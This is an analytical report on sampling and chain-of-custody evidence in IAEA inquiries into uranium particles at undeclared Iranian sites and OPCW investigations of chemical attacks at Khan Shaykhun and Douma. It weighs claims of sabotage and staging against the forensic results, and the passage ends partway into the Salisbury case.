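The composition of the natural uranium suggested that it came from conversion, the chemical steps that turn ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich. The agency did not sample a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, because Iran had demolished and levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

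In its May 2025 report, the IAEA dated its visit to Varamin to 28 September 2020, but in a February 2025 report in the same series, it dated the samples to August. This is probably a slip, but an accused state can use such a slip to question a custody record.

### How the agency linked the sites

Much of the agency's case depends on the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. Scientists there made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000, in experiments that Iran did not declare until 2003. Almost all of the metal came from a uranium compound that Iran had imported from a single foreign supplier. The compound was natural uranium, but it contained a distinctive trace of uranium-236, which the export papers recorded and the agency's measurements confirmed. This trace and the proportion of uranium-234 together serve as a signature of the imported material.

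In March 2022 Iran dissolved 302.7 kilograms of metal and solid waste from the laboratory at its conversion plant in Isfahan, while the agency monitored the work. The solution contained proportionally less uranium-236 than the laboratory's uranium, so other uranium without that isotope must have mixed with it. The agency could work out how much:

*laboratory's share of the uranium = uranium-236 ratio after mixing ÷ uranium-236 ratio before mixing*

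If the ratio fell by 5%, for example, then 5% of the uranium in the tank came from elsewhere. Iran replied that the tanks already held leftover material from earlier work, which it said was common at the plant. This may well be true, but it would mean the laboratory's waste contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003. The agency could not account for the difference.

Iran objected that nothing could be missing, because the waste had been under IAEA seal the whole time. The IAEA agreed that the waste had stayed sealed but concluded that Iran's original declaration was wrong. It had accepted the declared figure in 2003 because the uranium in the waste was hard to measure. The seals could show that nobody had removed anything since then, but they couldn't confirm that figure.

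The agency then compared the samples from the dissolved material with those from Turquzabad. Both contained natural uranium particles with the laboratory's signature. The agency concluded that the laboratory's uranium, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at Turquzabad.

The IAEA linked Varamin to Turquzabad mainly through shipping containers. The agency believes Varamin was a small undeclared plant that processed and converted uranium from 1999 to 2003. When Iran closed it, staff sorted the contents into 13 containers, five classed as essential and eight as non-essential. One container held small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The agency concluded that the containers ended up at Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018, and said the environmental samples from the two sites supported this.

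Other evidence connects the remaining sites. The agency concluded that staff at Lavisan-Shian had used the laboratory's metal to make neutron sources for small-scale tests of a weapon design. They also developed a housing for neutron detectors, and an identical one was used in an explosive test at Marivan in 2003. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) notes that the agency had not previously disclosed a direct connection between the four sites and the missing uranium.

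Natural uranium from Varamin and the laboratory does not account for the enriched particles the agency found at Turquzabad, and the agency has no assessment of where they came from.

### Iran's explanations, in order

In early 2019 Iran denied that Turquzabad had ever held undeclared material. It later suggested that the site was a scrapyard that might have received equipment from declared nuclear sites. A uranium plant at Bandar Abbas had sold equipment from the conversion plant, and that equipment was one possible source of the particles. The agency tested this explanation, as it had tested the claim about imported centrifuge parts, and rejected it because the particles at Turquzabad lacked key impurities that were common at Bandar Abbas.

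In March 2022, three years after the sampling, Iran told the agency that it had exhausted every other possibility and that sabotage explained the particles at Turquzabad. In its written reply to the agency's report that May, which the IAEA published, Iran attributed the allegations to "an ill-intended third party", meaning Israel.

Iran also raised the possibility of sabotage at Varamin, then said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt. The agency found no support for this in its samples or in satellite images. Iran replied that not finding the salt did not prove it was never made there. That is fair, since sodium sulphate dissolves in water and most of the buildings had been gone for 16 years, but a salt works would not explain the uranium.

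At Marivan, Iran said the depleted uranium might have come from mining by another country in the 1960s and 1970s. Mining does not produce depleted uranium, so the miners would presumably have had to bring it with them. On 31 May 2023 the agency reported that the matter was no longer outstanding (Liechtenstein, 2023, *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP Say Iran Resolves 2 Inquiries*). The agency has since stressed that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved", and it still believes Iran tested explosives for a nuclear weapon at Marivan.

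Iran made no such progress on the other two sites. In June 2023 it said it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the particles' origin. That August it said workers had dismantled every container at Turquzabad.

On 28 May 2025 Iranian officials presented the results of an intelligence investigation to the IAEA in Tehran. They described a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, working with citizens of at least three other countries to discredit Iran. Iran then called sabotage "the most probable indication" at Turquzabad and the possibility of it at Varamin "substantial and very real" in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated on 3 June as INFCIRC/1297. Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed Israel, according to Iran Daily's *Israel behind 'sabotage, contamination' in disputed sites*.

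### Iran's supporting arguments

Iran is right that an enemy supplied some of the information against it. Israel publicly named Turquzabad before the IAEA did, and Iran accuses Israel of sabotaging its nuclear programme and killing its scientists. Israel could probably also have reached the site, since it said in April 2018 that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from another warehouse in Tehran.

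This is a good reason to check Israeli documents and photographs carefully. It is a weaker objection to the samples, because inspectors collected those themselves and the agency's network of laboratories analysed them. The agency also used commercial satellite images, which anyone can buy. Iran complained that the agency had relied on one poor-quality satellite image to show that containers went from Varamin to Turquzabad. The agency has not published enough of its evidence for outsiders to judge that complaint.

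Iran and the agency also disagree about when Iran installed security cameras at one warehouse. Inspectors noticed an unusually large number of them during the 2019 visit, and in 2022 they asked whether the cameras had recorded any sabotage. Iran said it had installed them only after Netanyahu's speech, so they could not have recorded anything earlier. The agency replied that photographs, including some in the Iranian media, showed the cameras in place before the speech. Iran says no such photographs exist in its media and that the agency never showed it any. The agency could settle this by publishing a dated photograph.

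Even if Iran is wrong about the cameras, the recordings might not help. The owner may have erased old footage, or a saboteur may have avoided the cameras. But an inaccurate answer would make Iran's other statements less credible.

Iran's third argument is that all the containers at Turquzabad became scrap. The agency believes that some left intact in 2018 for an unknown destination. In April 2025 Iran showed a video in support of its claim, in which workers quickly took apart a container of the same kind, and offered a visit to the smelter that it said had received the metal. The agency was willing to go and take samples, but noted that this would explain neither the uranium particles nor what had happened to the containers' contents. It also said that satellite images did not fully support Iran's account.

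The video is reasonable evidence that workers could have dismantled the containers in the time available. It does not show that they did, or what was inside. Even if workers did scrap the containers, someone could have moved the contents elsewhere first.

### What a saboteur would have needed

A saboteur would have needed little uranium, since a gram can supply billions of detectable particles, but would have had difficulty getting the right kinds and leaving them in the right places. Turquzabad would have required natural uranium that had been through conversion, low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, and slightly depleted uranium. The saboteur would also have had to leave natural uranium at Varamin that fitted the account of containers moving between the two sites.

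A saboteur would also have needed some of the natural uranium at Turquzabad to match the laboratory's material. The agency had kept that material under seal since 2003, so the saboteur would have had to obtain some that had left before then, or more uranium from the foreign supplier. An intelligence service might have managed this. But the agency did not report the match until 2025, so the saboteur would have gone to a lot of trouble to plant a clue that got no public notice for six years.

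The match is stronger evidence that the uranium came from Iran's programme than that Iran had stored undeclared uranium at Turquzabad. A contaminated tool from the laboratory, sold as scrap, could have carried the same signature. Iran had earlier given an explanation involving different scrap equipment, but in June 2025 it denied that nuclear material or equipment had ever been at the site.

The enriched particles are harder to interpret. Someone trying to frame Iran would have had little reason to add uranium that fitted no known part of the story, but a saboteur who used dust from several foreign plants might have produced such a mixture by accident. A yard that stored equipment from several places could contain one too. Iran pointed out that the agency could not explain these particles either, which is true but does not particularly support the claim of sabotage.

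Timing is also a problem for Iran's account. If the saboteur came before the speech, enough uranium must have survived the scraping of the ground in November. If the saboteur came later, the cameras that Iran says it installed after the speech might have recorded the visit. Iran says the tenant altered the ground at the landlord's request before handing back the property. The work removed soil that might have helped Iran show where the uranium had been and how deep it went.

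The agency said the contamination at Turquzabad was so heavy and widespread that nuclear material must have been there. A few specks on one wall are unlikely to explain contamination like that, but the agency did not publish a map or the number of particles. A saboteur could also have scattered fine powder over a large area.

Iran supported its claim about the network with official documents in Persian, information from Western media and printed copies of two emails. When the agency asked for evidence of sabotage at Turquzabad itself, Iran had none. The agency replied that unsupported claims were not enough to change its assessment, and that its conclusions about Varamin did not depend only on samples. Iran said it might provide more documents later. A record of who entered the yard, when, and where they had obtained the uranium would be much more persuasive than evidence that others are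 hostile to Iran.

Better custody would not help to decide between storage and planting. One can express the comparison as odds:

*odds of storage after sampling = odds before × (chance of these particles if Iran stored uranium ÷ chance if someone planted it)*

Suppose, as an example, that such a mixture would turn up in half of real nuclear stores but only one in 50 planted sites. Finding it would multiply the odds of storage over planting by 25. If better seals and cleaner kits made inspectors 10% more likely to bring the particles safely to a laboratory, both chances would rise by 10%, because planted particles and particles from a real store would pass through the same seals, blanks and laboratories. The ratio would still be 25.

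Storage is a much better explanation than sabotage on the published evidence, because it accounts for the containers, the match and the cleaning without requiring a saboteur who had several kinds of uranium. A reader who distrusts the agency's unpublished evidence could reasonably be less confident, but would still need some reason to believe there was a saboteur.

### Showing the data to the accused

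Iran and the IAEA disagree about whether Iran received the evidence for the match. The agency reported in May 2025 that it had told Iran about the new results and asked for an explanation. It acknowledged that Iran had only recently heard about them and might need more time. Iran replied that it had "not received any information whatsoever".

Both statements might be partly true if the agency announced the match without supplying the measurements. Iran could not properly challenge the result without the isotope ratios, their margins of error, the number of matching particles and the locations where inspectors found them. The published report gives none of these.

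The number of particles matters because uranium-236 is hard to measure in a single small particle. If one atom in a million is uranium-236, a particle one micrometre across has about 10,000 such atoms. An instrument that counts 1% of them records 100, with a random error of about 10%. Measuring ten similar particles would reduce the error to about 3%, so a match based on ten would be much stronger than a match based on one. The strength of either match also depends on how many other batches of uranium have similar ratios.

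The OPCW has to include laboratory results, equipment and methods in its final inspection reports, and the inspected state keeps part of each sample. The IAEA's published account of the Turquzabad case mentions no such division of the dust, so Iran appears to have no portion to test and can check the result only through the agency's data.

The agency has some reason to be careful about what it shares with Iran. It said in the May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors planned to ask. Iran called the accusation slander. A state that learned which particles inspectors had found, and where, might learn how to clean the next site more thoroughly.

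That risk seems smaller for a site that Iran cleaned years ago. The agency could give Iran the ratios and errors without revealing its future plans. Or it could ask outside scientists to review the data in confidence, as it did with the centrifuge particles in 2005. The reviewers could include some whom Iran trusts. Either step would show whether the match is as good as the agency says, though it would not rule out that the particles were planted.

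### The 83.7% particles at Fordow

Iran had more success explaining particles at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant that the IAEA was already monitoring. On 21 January 2023 inspectors discovered that Iran had connected two cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, in a way "substantially different" from what it had declared. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched up to 83.7%, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Uranium particles enriched to 83.7% found in Iran*. That was close to weapons grade and well above the 60% that the cascades were supposed to reach.

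Uranium enriched to 83.7% has more than three times as many uranium-235 atoms for each uranium-238 atom as uranium enriched to 60%. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that Iran told the agency "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started producing the 60% material in November 2022. This was plausible, because enrichment can briefly rise too high when operators start a cascade or change the flow of gas through it.

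By the end of May the agency had evaluated the data, judged that Iran's information was "not inconsistent" with its explanation and said it had no further questions, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran reportedly convinces atomic watchdog to shut 2 inquiries on undeclared activity* (2023). The agency had used the same cautious wording about Syria's yellowcake. It closed the Iranian question in only about four months, but did not publish the data behind its judgement.

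Inspectors had much more information than at Turquzabad. They knew what the plant was for, the centrifuges were still there, and nobody disputed that the uranium belonged to Iran. Unlike deliberate production, an accidental fluctuation would leave a few highly enriched particles but no stockpile at that level. The agency had reported only particles. Planting would leave no such predictable pattern, because a saboteur can choose what to leave.

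### The Board's finding and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In its resolution, the Board blamed Iran for "sanitizing locations" and for repeatedly failing to give technically credible explanations for the particles. It demanded that Iran provide such explanations for two sites, disclose the current location of the material or contaminated equipment, and allow access for more samples. The finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material, so the Board did not rule separately on the sabotage claim, but it assumed in its resolution that the material had existed.

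Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined. The attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the IAEA reported that it and Iran had not discussed the unresolved particle questions since the May report.

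A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

As of November 2026, the agency had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since the June 2025 strikes, most recently on 12 to 15 September. It could not verify Iran's last known stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared just before the strikes.

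Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that inspection data must be kept confidential. At the Board's November meeting, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

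The attacks did not destroy the evidence that the agency had already taken out of Iran. It can still reanalyse any swipes it kept from Turquzabad and Varamin, and share the measurements. New evidence will be harder to get, because inspectors cannot currently visit the smelter or take deeper soil samples, and the 2025 strikes hit the Isfahan conversion plant where they had collected the particles for comparison.

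## Khan Shaykhun and Douma: samples from sites inspectors could not reach in time

IAEA inspectors wiped the surfaces at Turquzabad themselves, although they arrived almost five months after Israel named the site. OPCW inspectors never visited the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun after the sarin attack there on 4 April 2017. They relied on blood and tissue from victims, and on soil and debris that rescue workers and the Syrian government handed over. A year later, at Douma near Damascus, inspectors took their own samples, but not until two weeks after the attack. Custody was better at Douma, but the chemical evidence was weaker because chlorine leaves much less distinctive traces than sarin.

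### Six sources of samples from Khan Shaykhun

Khan Shaykhun was in rebel-held territory. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, whose job was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria but not who, considered a visit too dangerous. It also thought a visit would be worth less as time passed, since nobody could control who entered the site. Some casualties had crossed into a neighbouring country, so the mission sent two people there the next morning. The OPCW (2017) lists what it collected there and elsewhere:

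| Source | Samples | Start of the mission's custody | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsies abroad | Blood, brain, hair, liver and lung from three people | Collection, 5 April | All three people positive |
| Surviving casualties | Blood from 11, urine from five | Collection, 8 April and 1 May | Blood positive in eight, urine in three |
| Idlib Health Directorate, in the rebel-held area | Blood from seven, some urine and hair | Handover, April | Blood positive in all seven |
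| Syrian American Medical Society, an aid group | Blood and other specimens from seven | Handover, April | Four positive, three inconclusive |
| White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service | Clothing, soil, rock, vegetation, two dead birds, goat hair | Handover, 12 and 13 April | Sarin in soil from the crater |
| Syrian government | 20 samples, including soil, metal and a solvent blank | Handover, 18 June | Sarin in soil and metal from the crater |

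A positive blood result means "sarin or a sarin-like substance". Sarin loses its fluorine atom when it binds to blood protein, and the test puts a fluorine atom back, so a related chemical that differs only in that part of the molecule could give the same result. Laboratories found sarin itself in the soil, which largely resolves this ambiguity.

One of the hospital patients appeared to have physical injuries, and his blood and urine tested negative for sarin. The negative result is a small but useful check on the laboratories, because positive results from every patient would have been less believable.

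The mission ranked its evidence partly by custody. It treated specimens as primary evidence if it had watched hospital or laboratory staff take them. Samples that others had collected were secondary if testimony, documents and pictures supported them, and tertiary if not. The mission said that the supporting material usually gave "a good degree of confidence" in custody before handover, but that it could not verify the whole chain.

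The mission could check two of the Syrian medics' samples because the names on them matched people whose blood it had seen drawn. DNA tests showed that the two samples under each name came from the same person, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental match, and all four samples were positive. The mission then gave more weight to the medics' other positive samples. This was reasonable, though the DNA confirmed the labels on samples from only two of the 14 people.

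The two designated laboratories sometimes disagreed about whether soil samples contained sarin. Of the White Helmets' five samples of soil, rock and vegetation, the soil from the crater was the only one in which both found sarin. However, both found the first product of sarin's reaction with water in all five, so the disagreement probably reflects how little sarin remained.

### Why samples from opposing sides mattered

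The Syrian government's samples came through its Scientific Studies and Research Centre in Damascus. The centre's chemists reported that soil from the crater contained sarin, a by-product of sarin production, and hexamine, a chemical that can neutralise acid formed during sarin mixing. The OPCW's laboratory confirmed the sarin. The White Helmets' soil from the crater also contained all three substances.

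The White Helmets and the Syrian government both supplied soil, and the results matched. If only one of them had supplied it, the other side could have alleged tampering. Syria, for example, could have said that the White Helmets had added sarin. Neither side controlled the other's samples, so a forger would have needed the other side's help to make both sets agree. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, writes that the matching results helped dispel concerns about custody.

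The government blamed the rebels for the sarin, so its samples were not an admission of responsibility. They support the finding that there was sarin in the crater, but provide little evidence of who put it there.

The two sets of samples were also less independent than they look. The government said an unnamed volunteer from Khan Shaykhun had collected its samples, and both sides took soil from the same crater. If someone had poured sarin into the crater beforehand, it would have contaminated both sets. The blood and autopsy specimens are the best evidence against this, because faking them would have required exposing people to sarin too.

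### Comparing impurities with Syria's stock

The Security Council had tasked another body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, with assigning responsibility. The chemical argument in the Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) concerns methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), which produces sarin when mixed with isopropanol, a common alcohol. The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's declared DF when it removed the stock in 2014, so investigators had reference material that inspectors had collected themselves.

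A designated laboratory analysed five of these samples, and the investigators reasoned as follows:

1. All five samples contained an impurity called hexafluorophosphate, as did the samples from Khan Shaykhun.
2. In experiments, this impurity formed when chemists made DF with hydrogen fluoride, but not when they used another common reagent. It did not form during long storage, and distillation could not remove it.
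3. Two of the five samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. Sarin made from such DF contains two further groups of impurities, isopropyl phosphates and isopropyl phosphorofluoridates. The samples from Khan Shaykhun contained both.

The Mechanism concluded that the DF had "very likely" come from Syria. It also inferred that the producer had considerable skill and something like a chemical plant, because hydrogen fluoride is dangerous to handle.

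The markers are strong evidence of how the DF was made, but weaker evidence that only Syria could have made it. The Mechanism said that the markers "are believed to be unique", but described no comparison with DF from other producers. Hexafluorophosphate alone could come from any producer who used hydrogen fluoride, so the case for Syrian origin depends on how rare the whole combination of markers is.

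The declared stock had also left Syria three years before the attack. If the match is right, Syria had kept some DF back or made more in the same way, or someone had taken some before the removal. The Mechanism acknowledged that the chemistry identified the source of the DF and not the people who released the sarin.

### Syria's and Russia's objections

Syria told the investigators that someone had blown up a 25-litre container of sarin on the road, using no more than 10 kilograms of explosive, and had planted metal fragments to make the crater look like the work of a bomb. It pointed out that there were no bomb tail or fins. It also argued that sarin could still be found after ten days because the explosion had been badly planned and had not dispersed it all.

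The Mechanism had forensic institutes and explosives experts examine photographs and videos. They noted that a metal cabinet 3 to 5 metres from the crater showed little damage, and that a piece of metal was buried too deep for an explosion on the surface to be likely. They thought a heavy object falling at high speed was a better explanation. This is a good argument against a surface explosion, although the experts could not examine the crater itself.

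The Mechanism's reply about the remaining sarin was less convincing. It calculated that a bomb would release 150 to 250 litres and leave 10% to 15% of that, or 15 to 37.5 litres, on the ground. It said this was more than a 25-litre device would leave. But a 25-litre device that failed to disperse 60% of its contents would also leave 15 litres, and Syria was claiming this kind of failure.

Russia complained that the investigators had worked at a distance. They had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and they took no samples when they went to Shayrat, the airbase from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. The Mechanism replied that someone had disturbed the crater and later filled it with concrete, and that an armed group on the UN's terrorist list controlled the town. It also saw little chance of finding traces of one chemical bomb on a base covering about 10 square kilometres.

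The reply about the crater is convincing, but the inspectors should probably have taken samples at Shayrat. They were already there, and although a negative result would have meant little, Syria would have found a positive one very hard to explain.

The investigators also found irregularities that could support a claim of staging:

- Hospital records showed 57 patients arriving before the attack, or so soon afterwards that they could hardly have made the journey.
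- A rescue team reported detecting sarin with a device not known to be able to detect it.
- One patient's blood was negative while the urine contained a sarin breakdown product, which medical experts called impossible. The Mechanism blamed cross-contamination. The fact-finding mission's own results show the same combination in a second patient.

The Mechanism did not investigate the hospital times, so it left open the legitimate question of whether they reflected staging or poor record-keeping in an emergency. But the fact-finding mission had already set aside three patients as inconclusive, including the two with contradictory results, and none of these problems affects the blood and tissue samples that the mission had watched staff take.

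A metal filler cap from the crater looked like one from a Syrian chemical bomb, but the Mechanism gave it less weight because nobody could document its custody. The Mechanism also found no specific record confirming that a Syrian aircraft had bombed the town at that time. It still said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible, and its head, Edmond Mulet, presented this finding to the Security Council in November 2017, according to the United Nations. Russia vetoed attempts to extend the Mechanism's mandate, which ended that month. Hart reports in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria* that the Council and the OPCW's Executive Council remained deadlocked over Syria's responsibility.

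### Two weeks' delay at Douma

The Douma attack took place on 7 April 2018, as rebels were losing control of the town. Syria asked for inspectors, denied responsibility and accused a rebel group's media wing of fabricating the attack. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), the full team was in Damascus by 15 April, but mines and the risk of attack kept it out of Douma. On 18 April, gunmen fired on a security team scouting the sites, and someone threw a grenade.

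The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April. By then the dead, 43 according to witnesses, were already buried, so the mission had no autopsies or samples from the bodies. Syrian officials also refused to open some locked apartments in one of the buildings, saying they had no authority to force entry.

The inspectors used their own equipment and filmed the sampling, with Syrian officials present. They gave Syria portions of the samples, and a Syrian representative watched OPCW laboratory staff split the rest. This gave Syria the same protection it would have had in an ordinary inspection. The mission also oversaw blood sampling from people who said they had been exposed, and accepted other samples from witnesses. A later OPCW investigation used data from 70 environmental and biomedical samples.

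In its July interim report, the OPCW (2018) said that the laboratories had found no nerve agents or their breakdown products, which contradicted early reports of sarin. The laboratories found various chlorinated organic chemicals in samples from the two sites where inspectors had seen yellow gas cylinders.

Chlorine gas disperses quickly, so investigators have to look for the compounds it leaves behind. Those they found in wood included bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol. Bornyl chloride can form when hydrogen chloride reacts with pinene, a component of conifer resin. Trichlorophenol can form when chlorine reacts with phenols, which are also present in wood.

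The mission concluded in March 2019 that objects at both sites had been in contact with "reactive chlorine". It defined that term to include hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. It therefore needed other evidence, such as the cylinders and witness accounts, to conclude that the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas. It could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical.

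Russia rejected the report and said the White Helmets had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019). In May the OPCW (2019) published replies to Syria's and Russia's technical objections.

### The critics' best chemical argument

Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the OPCW. In June 2018, staff drafted the interim report that the OPCW later published as *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018). An inspector objected in an email that the draft overstated the case for chlorine gas. The inspector wrote that many of the compounds were present only in traces, in some cases at one or two parts per billion, and that other chlorine-containing chemicals could have produced them. The published report was more cautious than the draft. Both the draft and the email later leaked.

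The argument is strongest on background levels. Bleach and chlorinated water can produce such compounds in a home, and manufacturers have used some chlorinated phenols to preserve wood. The mission's final report said that the compounds "are not naturally present in the environment", but this does not show that the levels were unusual for a home. To show that, investigators would need samples of similar materials from homes where nobody had released chlorine.

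If, to use invented figures, half of Douma's homes contained these compounds at such levels, two randomly chosen homes would both contain them one time in four. If only one home in 50 did, both would contain them one time in 2,500. The laboratories could measure the compounds perfectly in either case, but finding them in both homes would be much stronger evidence in the second.

A low concentration does not rule out the use of chlorine, however, because the amount left after two weeks depends on the material, how much gas reached it and what happened to it afterwards. Bleach could fairly easily explain one stained plank, but it is a less natural explanation for related compounds near both cylinders. The criticism therefore shows only that the chemistry did not prove the use of chlorine gas by itself.

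Better chemical analysis would also have done little to settle the claim that the attack was staged. If someone had carried the cylinders into the buildings and opened the valves, the wood would have reacted with the same gas. As with Iran's claim of planted uranium, investigators had to look for evidence of how the material arrived.

### The leaks and the inquiry

The other main dissent concerned how the cylinders had arrived. In May 2019 an academic group, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, published a leaked engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector. The inspector thought it more likely that both cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The fact-finding mission's final report had reached a different view. Outside experts had modelled the impacts for the mission, and their results were consistent with a cylinder making the hole in each roof.

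The Director-General opened an inquiry in July 2019. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former officials, Inspectors A and B, had broken their duty of confidentiality. Inspector A had written the engineering assessment. The inquiry described A's part in the Douma investigation as minor and noted that B had left the OPCW well before the final report.

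These facts are relevant to how much the two inspectors knew about the later work, but they don't settle whether their criticisms were correct, because the inquiry investigated the leaks and did not review the chemistry or the engineering afresh. The OPCW could have answered more of its critics by publishing the concentrations and the background samples it had used for comparison, or by asking outside chemists to review them.

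*Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues more broadly that the mission attributed every relevant observation to a chemical attack without considering any competing explanation. It also criticises the mission for merging the witnesses' statements into one account without analysing the discrepancies.

### How the 2023 investigation treated staging

A separate OPCW team, the Investigation and Identification Team, tried to identify those responsible. It could establish facts but could not assign individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that Syria had broken the convention (OPCW, 2023). An earlier report, on sarin attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, describes the team's approach. The team based its conclusions on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of all the evidence, so they did not depend on any single sample (OPCW, 2020).

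On Douma, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders. It also checked the claim that the attack was staged against the samples, witness statements, and models of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. It reported that it had obtained no concrete information to support the claim. Syria, which had promoted the claim, refused to cooperate with the team.

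This was a better test than the 2019 report had provided, though the team still depended on samples and measurements from the first investigation. Staging the attack would also have required dozens of bodies, chlorine at two sites, damage that would persuade engineers the cylinders had fallen from the air, and many witnesses who kept to the same false story. An attack from the air is the better explanation overall, mainly because of this other evidence rather than the chlorine compounds.

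### New access since Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Early the next year, medical workers from Douma told AFP that his government had pressured them in 2018 to say falsely that there had been no chemical attack. Their accounts weaken earlier testimony that the attack was staged. They also show that an accused government can interfere with witnesses even when it cannot reach the samples, although witnesses may feel pressure from a new government too.

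OPCW teams returned to Syria in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 places and collected 19 samples, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Most of this work concerned Syria's incomplete weapons declaration. Inquiries into alleged attacks resumed inside the country only in November 2025. The following month, inspectors took samples at a site near Aleppo (OPCW 2026). The OPCW then postponed further interviews and visits until June 2026 because of regional unrest.

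No published result from this new access appears to include fresh samples from Khan Shaykhun or Douma. After so many years, such samples would probably add little. Inspectors may learn more from the old weapons. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun, but the OPCW's description of the find in its May report does not include that comparison.

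If the match is confirmed, investigators could compare the filler cap from the crater with caps on bombs that inspectors had found themselves, to see whether the design is the same. This comparison would not make up for the missing custody record, because someone could still have placed a genuine Syrian cap in the crater. Any DF or sarin residue in the bombs could also provide a new test of the impurity match.

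Syria has since begun destroying the weapons. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs by September 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Inspectors need to photograph, measure and sample such bombs before they are destroyed, and the OPCW had raised the preservation of evidence in its talks with Syria about destroying them. Evidence can be lost even when a government cooperates. Syria's army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW.

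Documents and former officials may reveal more about who ordered and carried out the attacks than new soil samples could. Syria arrested 18 chemical weapons suspects, and Russia mocked the renewed investigation (Al-Bab, *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects*, 2026). By October 2026 Syria had given the OPCW around 100,000 documents on the former government's chemical weapons programme (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). If these include authentic flight orders or weapons records for 4 April 2017 or 7 April 2018, investigators could check them against the aircraft movements that the Assad government denied.

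## Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine: samples tested at the accuser's request

Britain, Germany and Ukraine have each invited the OPCW to examine evidence of a poisoning or attack that they suspected Russia of carrying out. In these cases the accuser hosted the inspectors, whereas at Douma the accused government hosted them and received portions of their samples. The OPCW's published accounts of the three countries' cases mention no portion for Russia. Russia has disputed all the results. The OPCW says that in one case Russia mistook a chemical from a routine quality check for evidence from the scene.

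### How a technical assistance visit works

Article VIII, paragraph 38(e) of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states ask the OPCW's staff for technical help, including the evaluation of chemicals. The Director-General decides whether to send a team and gives it a mandate. The team can take samples, accept samples the host has already collected, or both. The OPCW's laboratory then prepares the samples for the designated laboratories, as it does after an inspection.

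The OPCW sends its report first to the state that asked for the visit, which can then ask the OPCW to share it more widely. In 2018, at Britain's request, the OPCW sent the full report to all member states, including Russia, and published a summary (OPCW, *Salisbury incident*). Ukraine received three reports and asked the OPCW to publish each one in full the same day.

The accused state appears to have no right to a portion of the sample, because the convention gives that right to the *inspected* state, and during an assistance visit the OPCW is not inspecting the accused. This makes more sense when no state is accused, as may be the case when a government wants help identifying the contents of a leaking barrel. But when the host is accusing another state, the usual protection goes to the host instead of the accused, which needs it more.

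Russia can read the OPCW's report if the accuser shares it, but it cannot read the designated laboratories' own reports. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü said the OPCW withholds the laboratories' reports from all member states to protect the laboratories' identities.

### What the team collected in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Britain said Russia had smeared a Novichok agent on his door handle. Russia denied involvement.

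An advance party from the OPCW arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked from 21 to 23 March. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) lists three sets of samples:

- blood from the three patients, whose identities the team checked against official photo documents
- environmental samples that the team took at places likely to hold residue
- portions of samples that the British authorities had already taken.

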